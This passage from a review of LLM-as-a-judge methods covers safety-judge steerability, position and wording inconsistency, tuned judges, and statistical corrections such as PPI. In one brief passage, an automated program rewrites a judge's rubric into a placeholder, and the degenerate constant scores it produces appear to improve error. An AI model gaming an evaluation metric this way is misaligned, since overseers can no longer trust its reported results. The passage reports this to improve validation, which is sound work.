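Steerᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ 1{ fᵢ(xₙ | s′) ≠ fᵢ(xₙ | s) }

The original policy had five categories, including misinformation, self-harm and hate. It generally allowed neutral information about these subjects and prohibited harmful content. Under one altered policy, all content about self-harm counted as safe and all sexual content counted as unsafe. Under a stricter one, any mention of the five categories counted as unsafe, even a request for resources on self-harm.

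On the multilingual requests, the new policies changed the correct label in more than 15% of cases, but the judges changed their verdicts in only about 5%. Even if every change was correct, the judges would have kept the old verdict on about two thirds of the requests whose label had changed. Removing the original policy from the prompt changed accuracy by no more than about two points. A judge can therefore agree well with human labels under a standard policy without relying much on the policy's text.

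The judges could generally follow an unusual definition. When the policy made any mention of a ball sport unsafe and everything else safe, most of them labelled more than 95% of a set of sports and other texts correctly. Some judges had difficulty when the policy conflicted with what they would normally call harmful. Under the sports policy, a harmful request that doesn't mention a ball sport counts as safe. Most judges labelled such requests as safe, but the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, were wrong on 15% to 45% of the multilingual set.

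Neutral labels made the judges more flexible, as they did with some of the swapped codebooks, but did not reliably make them more accurate. Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed every reference to safety, but kept the rules the same. The judges then changed their verdicts more than twice as often in response to the new policies. With the policy on self-harm and sexual content, balanced accuracy on the multilingual requests rose from 57.5% to 68.1%. But when the judges assessed replies to those requests under the strictest policy, it fell from 68.4% to 49.4%.

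Some of this rigidity may be deliberate, since developers may train safety judges to resist altered instructions, but it is still a problem for an organisation with a legitimate policy of its own. Steerability had no clear relationship with accuracy, so a standard accuracy test would not show which judges can follow a new policy. GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most steerable judges, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least.

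### Consistency is not correctness

Measuring whether a judge contradicts itself requires no human labels. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, a test with 650 questions and six answers to each. For each question, the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different strength. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six.

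The table shows how often the verdict on a pair changed when the answers switched places.

| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People (50 questions) | 14.5% | 33.2% |

Every model contradicted itself much more often when the answers were similar. Human judgements also conflicted much more often on similar answers, but a different person judged each order of the answers, so the human figures measure disagreement between people rather than self-contradiction.

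Feng and colleagues also counted how many of a judge's 30 verdicts on a question would have to change for them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average on hard pairs was 4.1, so at least that many verdicts must be wrong, whatever the true ranking is. Most of these came from the order of the answers, and circular preferences added little. The verdict changed with the order on 25.0% of pairs, which is 3.75 of the 15, and each of those pairs needs at least one change.

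A judge that called every pair a tie would score perfectly on both measures. Feng and colleagues found that judges with fewer contradictions tended to make fewer errors on 599 questions with known answers (a rank correlation of about 0.89). That comparison covers 13 models of very different ability, so it is a reason to prefer one judge over another, but it doesn't show that a particular consistent verdict is right. Contradictions on hard pairs may do little harm if the two answers are about equally good.

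Consistency also depends on how the prompt is worded. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items under two instructions that were meant to ask for the same thing. One version asks whether a statement is "factually correct", for example, and the other whether it is "accurate". Since a judge may also give different answers to an identical prompt, the researchers subtracted that effect:

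ΔJSS = agreement between the two wordings − agreement when the same wording is repeated

Claude Haiku rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. It gave the same rating 99.8% of the time when the prompt was repeated exactly and 79.2% of the time when the prompt was reworded, a drop of 20.6 percentage points.

Averaged over the judges, that loss was 18.1 points for rating coherence, 5.7 for judging whether a statement was true, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses, and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. Several judges came from the same company and may share weaknesses, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also ran an analysis that did not treat them as independent. In that analysis, only the effects for coherence and truth clearly exceeded the 2 points they had set as a meaningful difference.

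Of the four tasks, only coherence used a rating scale, and coarse scales are known to produce inconsistent verdicts. But the scale does not explain the whole effect, because coherence remained the least stable task when the researchers reduced the ratings to two categories. "Coherent" is also a vaguer standard than "true", so a small change in wording may change how the judge interprets it. No independent reviewer checked that the paired instructions were equivalent, so some of the measured instability could be a reasonable response to a real difference between them.

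Stability was again separate from accuracy, though the judges did poorly on both when rating coherence. Only 6 of the 25 judges met the researchers' accuracy standard for coherence.

### Prompted judges and tuned ones

*JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) is an early example of a tuned judge. The researchers trained open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters on judgements by GPT-4. The tuned models then agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time, which showed that a small model could imitate a large judge cheaply, but not that the verdicts were right.

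Tuning usually makes a small judge more consistent. Feng and colleagues compared six tuned judges with the models they were tuned from. The table gives the share of hard pairs on which the verdict changed with the order of the answers.

| Tuned judge | Starting model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7% | 49.0% |
| JudgeLRM-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7% | 75.7% |
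| M-Prometheus-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% | 52.8% |
| JudgeLRM-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% | 64.3% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | Mistral-7B | 76.5% | 59.2% |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 44.0% |

Five of the six tuned judges improved. The exception was JudgeLRM-3B, which Feng and colleagues suspect got worse because it learned biases from its training data. The best tuned judge, the small Skywork-Critic-8B, was about as consistent as GPT-5-Chat but well behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the large models.

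A small tuned model beat a much larger prompted one at finding translation errors. Dang and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters whose F1 on Chinese-to-English errors was 0.22, slightly above GPT-5.5's 0.21. They first tuned it on human-marked errors without any written reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. Its F1 rose to 0.29, while a tuned encoder reached 0.28. The gain came from fewer false alarms. The share of flagged wording that annotators had also marked rose from 16% to 24%, while the share of marked wording that the model found fell slightly, from 40% to 37%. The model apparently learned from the labels how much annotators usually mark, which is hard to put into an instruction. Dang and colleagues suggest that further gains might mostly mean a closer match to individual annotators' preferences.

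A judge tuned for one standard may have trouble with another. Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron Safety Guard, two classifiers tuned on examples of safe and unsafe text, did significantly worse than the other judges when Alloula and colleagues gave them the policy on ball sports. The third tuned safety judge, gpt-oss-safeguard, did not have this problem. OpenAI trained it to label content by policy, so the kind of tuning may matter more than whether a judge is tuned. Three models are too few to establish this, and they differ in size and design.

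Checking an answer against a source may not require a chat model. Kumar and colleagues built a checker from a small entailment model. On answers based closely on a source, it found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for a prompted judge that also had the source. It also raised a quarter fewer false alarms than the judge. But its balanced accuracy was only 52.2% on summaries, which paraphrase their sources more freely.

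### What judges do well, and what helps them

LLM judges became popular because they agree with people when the difference is clear. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences about 70% of the time when two models were close in quality and nearly 100% of the time when one was much better. The SAGE results show the same pattern for consistency. LLM judges are therefore much more reliable for ranking models of very different strength than for picking the best of several answers by one model.

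A reference answer can help a judge a great deal when a question has one correct answer. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to ten mathematics questions, and it failed in 14 of 20 cases with the ordinary prompt. It failed in only three when it first worked out its own answer and used that as a reference. The test was very small and the model dates from 2023, but the results show that a judge can overlook an error in a problem it can solve.

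More reasoning also makes judges somewhat more consistent. Feng and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model, at three levels of reasoning effort and found fewer contradictions as the level increased. Consistency improved more when the judge wrote one set of criteria for each question and used it for every pair of answers. This reduced changes of verdict by 16.1%, which suggests that judges otherwise apply different standards to different pairs.

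Criteria can also keep a judge from flagging things that are not errors. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, stating the requirements for an answer reduced false alarms by an average of 3.59 per error-free answer, more than any other addition to the prompt. It did not help the judge find more real errors; the judge needed the source for that.

For cultural errors, by contrast, more detailed criteria mainly made the open model Gemma 4 31B flag more. With definitions and examples of each error type, it found 38.5% of the errors in *JuICE* instead of 34.0%, but the share of its flags that were right fell from 59.8% to 52.1%, and its F1 rose only from 0.43 to 0.44. When the examples showed only obvious errors, such as grammatical mistakes and false facts, the judge found fewer errors in four of the five subtler categories.

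## How to check and correct an LLM judge

Reference answers and explicit criteria reduce a judge's errors, but the remaining errors still distort comparisons between systems. Suppose a judge passes 88% of good answers and 56% of bad ones, the rates at which ChatGPT answered "same" for equivalent and non-equivalent news sentences in 2023. System A gives a good answer 80% of the time, and system B 60% of the time. The judge passes 81.6% of A's answers (0.80 × 88% + 0.20 × 56%) and 75.2% of B's, so the measured gap is 6.4 points when the real gap is 20.

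### Working back to the true rate

Let t be the share of good answers that the judge passes (the true-pass rate) and f the share of bad answers that it passes (the false-pass rate). Then

observed rate = true rate × t + (1 − true rate) × f

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (t − f)

For system A this is (0.816 − 0.56) / 0.32 = 0.80, and for system B it is (0.752 − 0.56) / 0.32 = 0.60. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. The denominator, t − f, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often.

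Dividing by 0.32 also multiplies the random error by about 3.1. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the corrected rate needs about ten times as many judged answers (1/0.32² = 9.8) to be as precise as the raw rate. That may be affordable, because judge labels are cheap.

Getting enough human labels to estimate t and f is a bigger problem. Here each rate comes from 25 cases, and the 95% interval for the difference between them runs from about 0.07 to 0.52. The corrected gap between A and B could therefore be anything from 12 to 91 points. If the judge had made two more mistakes in each class, t would have been 80% and f 64%, and the formula would have given system A an impossible 110%.

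*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) reports that correction methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. Correcting a weak judge takes many more. With this judge, estimating A's true rate to within 5 points would take about 2,300 labelled answers, half good and half bad, even with unlimited judge labels. People could get the same precision by grading about 250 of A's answers.

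Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is better than applying the same human labels directly to the system's answers. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers, its accuracy must be at least about 85%, and higher if the system's true rate is far from 50%. None of the seven judges they tested met this condition on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

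### When the error rates differ between systems

The correction seems to save more labelling when comparing two systems, because f cancels out and the corrected gap is the observed gap divided by t − f. With the judge in the example, measuring the 20-point gap to within 5 points would take about 420 labelled answers, compared with about 1,230 for direct human grading. This works only if the judge has the same error rates on both systems.

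Suppose B's bad answers are more persuasive, and the judge passes 80% of them instead of 56%. B's observed rate rises to 84.8%. The formula still uses 56%, so it corrects B's rate to 90%, while A's corrected rate stays at 80%. The correction therefore widens B's false lead from 3.2 points to 10.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure with real models. The table compares the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with Mistral Large as the judge. Positive numbers mean Gemma is ahead, and brackets give 95% intervals.

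| Method | Biology (true gap +4.8 points) | Mathematics (true gap +0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Formula, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

On biology, J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so the same error rates clearly should not be used for both. On mathematics the values were closer (0.40 and 0.52), and the interval for their difference included zero, yet correcting with shared rates still put Qwen clearly ahead when there was practically no gap. Similar values of J are therefore necessary for sharing error rates, but not sufficient. Estimating the rates separately removes this bias, but it doubles the labelling, and on biology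 the resulting interval was too wide to be useful.

### Combining a few human labels with many judge labels

The last row of the table uses a different approach. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, needs human labels for a random sample of the system's own answers. It measures the judge's net error on that sample and subtracts it:

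estimate = judge's pass rate on unlabelled answers − (judge's pass rate on labelled answers − human pass rate on labelled answers)

Suppose the judge passes 81.6% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. On 200 labelled answers, the judge passes 84% and people pass 78%. The corrected estimate of the pass rate is 81.6 − (84 − 78), or 75.6%.

PPI never divides by J, so a small J cannot blow up the result. But a poor judge can still make the estimate worse than the human labels alone. For system A, the judge and the human labels disagree on about 21% of answers, and PPI's variance would be about 30% higher than that of the plain human average. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight, λ, that depends on how informative the judge is:

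estimate = human pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled answers − judge's pass rate on labelled answers)

If λ is 0, the judge has no influence, and if λ is 1, the result is ordinary PPI. The best λ for system A is about 0.34, which gives an estimate of 77.2% in the example.

The labels have to come from the system under test. The judge in the example overstates B's rate by 15.2 points and A's by only 1.6, even though t and f are the same for both, because B gives more bad answers. Subtracting the error measured on B from A's score would give 66.4% instead of 80%. Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula because it stays unbiased when the share of good answers changes, as long as t and f stay the same.

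PPI is the better choice when the labels come from the right system. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI's variance in large samples is always smaller than the formula's, and that for yes/no labels, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method of this kind can be. But PPI still can't fully correct for a very poor judge. In Fiedler's biology test, its estimates put the right model ahead but overstated the lead by about 10 points.

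### Judging a system that is better than the judge

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how many human labels a judge can save. They consider yes/no scores, human labels on a random sample, and any estimator that is guaranteed to be unbiased. However many judge labels there are, they can make the human labels worth at most this many times their number:

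maximum factor = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. For system A, ρ² is 0.11 and the factor is 1.12, so 200 human labels plus unlimited judge labels would be about as informative as 224 human labels alone.

The main theorem concerns a judge that agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system is right. For such a judge, ρ² is at most one half, so the factor is at most two. A team that would need 1,000 human labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with one. This is the situation when a newly released model is better at its task than the available judges are at judging it.

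The limit applies even when agreement is high. If a system is right 96% of the time and the judge agrees with the human labels 95% of the time, the judge makes slightly more mistakes than the system. A "bad" verdict could then easily be the judge's mistake, so counting "bad" verdicts is a poor way to measure how often the system fails.

Raw scores can even reverse the ranking of strong systems. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. One system gets those 80 and 10 others right, and a second gets the same 80 and 15 others right. If the judge's answers serve as the key, the first system scores 90 and the second only 85, because each system is marked wrong on the questions that it got right and the judge got wrong.

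In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the factor stayed below two, and often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B on MMLU. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes/no answers raised the factor, but not above two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the system it judges, so it applies equally to models of late 2026.

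The limit is less strict if judging is easier than answering. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system it evaluates could reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by up to a factor of four. A reliable reference answer or enough data to train a specialised evaluator can make judging much easier. Sampling different groups of questions separately might also help, but in their experiments it rarely reduced the labels needed by more than a factor of two for frontier models.

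### Restricting the judge's possible error rates

Judge labels would be much more useful if the judge's error rates, t and f, were already known. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance with known error rates and with rates estimated from the same human labels. For system A, with ten judge labels for every human one, its formulas imply that using the judge would be equivalent to having about twice as many human labels if t and f were known exactly, but only about 11% more if they had to be estimated.

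Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, is a compromise between the two. It estimates three numbers together: how often the system fails, how often the judge flags those failures, and how often it wrongly flags good answers. It picks the values that make the observed human and judge labels most probable, while keeping the judge's two rates within ranges calculated from the human labels. By default these ranges are 75% credible intervals, which narrow as the number of human labels grows.

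The method assumes that the answers are independent and that the judge's error rates are the same on labelled and unlabelled answers. It also needs the ranges to contain the true error rates, or nearly contain them. Fixing an error rate at the wrong value creates a bias that more data will not remove. When failures are rare, an error in the false-flag rate causes the most bias. The proofs cover only fixed values, not ranges estimated from the same labels.

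On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with alternatives such as PPI++. Grouping answers by the judge's stated confidence and estimating each group separately cut the error by up to about 23% on the comments and 30% on the replies, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. Because this error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, these maximum reductions are equivalent to having about 10%, 30% and 43% more human labels, respectively. Grouping only requires error rates to differ between the groups, so it can help even though stated confidence is a poor guide to whether an answer is right.

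These tests favoured the judge, since in the main experiments Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters judged smaller systems, with half a billion and 7 billion. The estimator allows some bias, so Dorner and colleagues' theorem does not strictly apply to it, but the results give no reason to think it would replace most of the human labels needed to evaluate a frontier model.

### A validation procedure

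People should grade a random sample of each system's answers on the actual task, using the judge's criteria and without seeing its verdicts. About 200 graded answers per system is a reasonable start, enough to measure a pass rate of 80% to within about 5.5 percentage points. Some of the graded answers should stay unused until the judge's prompt is final.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a program that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its 1-to-5 ratings of code closer to expert ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unreadable and the software recorded a 3 for everything, yet the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. A validation should therefore count unreadable replies and compare the judge with a constant answer. In another case, a wrong reference label led the program to delete correct compliance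 rules, so the labels need checking too. People should reread some of the cases where the judge and the label agree, as well as those where they disagree, to catch errors the two share.

The results should show t, f and J for each system, with intervals. Overall agreement isn't enough, because Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85% agreement can get a system's score wrong by 15 points in either direction, which could reverse the order of two systems almost 30 points apart. The results should also separate clear cases from close ones, with people deciding which are close. If 90% of cases are clear and the judge gets 98% of those right but only 60% of the close ones, its overall accuracy is still 94%.

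Minimal pairs test whether a judge notices small differences in meaning. The tester takes a good answer and changes one decisive detail, such as "fell 4%" to "fell 14%". A second set changes only the wording, because a judge that rejects every altered answer would pass the first test. Even a judge that catches all of 60 decisive changes may still miss up to about 5% of such changes in general.

Before pairs of answers are used to test a judge, people should check whether they can see the intended difference in quality. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), raters compared pairs of answers designed to differ in quality. Both raters preferred the better answer in 91 of 100 pairs when the intended difference was moderate, but in only one of 100 when it was slight. A judge that calls the slightly different pairs ties would therefore agree with the human raters.

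If a judge prefers longer answers, its verdicts alone can't show whether those answers are better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) points out that any correction for length therefore rests on an assumption, which a few trusted labels can test for each judge and task. Another solution is to use pairs that present the same content in two ways, so that a change in the verdict must come from the presentation.

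The baseline for an LLM judge's agreement with people is how often people agree with each other on the same items. *Judging the Judges* (2024) uses a simple task on which people mostly agree, and notes that judges are hard to assess where human agreement is low. A judge that matches one person as often as a second person does is about as good as another human rater, though both may be unreliable.

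The form of the question also affects how closely a judge appears to agree with people. A rater who finds both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable usually has to choose one. If people tend to choose "not toxic" in such cases and the judge chooses "toxic", they appear to disagree even though each might have selected both answers if allowed. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity. With the usual validation, they picked a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they picked after allowing for ambiguity. Letting raters select every reasonable answer, or adding a "maybe" option, records this ambiguity.

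Any change to the judge, even to its prompt, calls for a new check. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), naming and describing a bias in the prompt raised one Gemma 4 model's accuracy on a test of bias towards authority from 51% to 75%, so error rates measured with the old prompt would no longer apply. Zheng and colleagues also warned that scores for single answers may shift when the judge model changes. Rechecking a changed judge takes little work because it can grade answers that people have already labelled. Using the judge on a new system requires new human labels, since it may make different errors on that system's answers.

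### Accept, coarsen, tune or ask people

The statistical corrections fix an average but don't change any individual verdict, so they can help rank systems but not decide whether to block a particular reply.

An LLM judge can be used without correction if it agrees with human raters about as well as they agree with each other, including on close cases, and if its possible bias is small compared with the differences that matter. This is most likely when the systems being compared differ greatly in quality or when a question has a short reference answer. When one strong system narrowly leads another, Fiedler's mathematics test is a reason to distrust even a corrected score.

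If people can't apply the scale consistently, a coarser one may help, as merging close word senses helped the lexicographers agree. But judgements of coherence stayed relatively unstable even with only two categories. A coarser scale is also the wrong remedy if it removes the distinction that matters, such as that between a good answer and one that is good except for a wrong figure.

Tuning makes sense when people agree with each other but the judge uses a different threshold, and when several hundred labels are available. Giving the judge any missing source or rule is worth trying first. Further rewriting of the prompt may achieve little. In Wahi's project, improvement levelled off over six rounds of changes to a judge's rubric, and only a fixed output order reliably helped, although a model had supplied most of the reference scores. Tuning has better evidence, such as the small tuned judge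 that beat GPT-5.5 at marking translation errors. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also describes tuned judges as often better than prompted frontier models and less prone to common biases. The title suggests that this advantage may not last, so a tuned judge needs rechecking on answers from newer systems.

People can judge the close cases if there are few enough of them. An easy way to find these cases is to check whether the verdict changes when two answers switch places. Another is to check whether different models disagree, which also helped the lexicographers find many faulty word-sense labels. People also need to label a random sample of the undisputed cases, because models can make the same mistake. The disputed cases must stay in the final score, because Dorner and colleagues warn that leaving them out creates a new bias if a judge abstains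 more often on some systems' answers than on others'. The score should therefore combine separate estimates for the disputed and undisputed cases, weighted by their share of all the answers.
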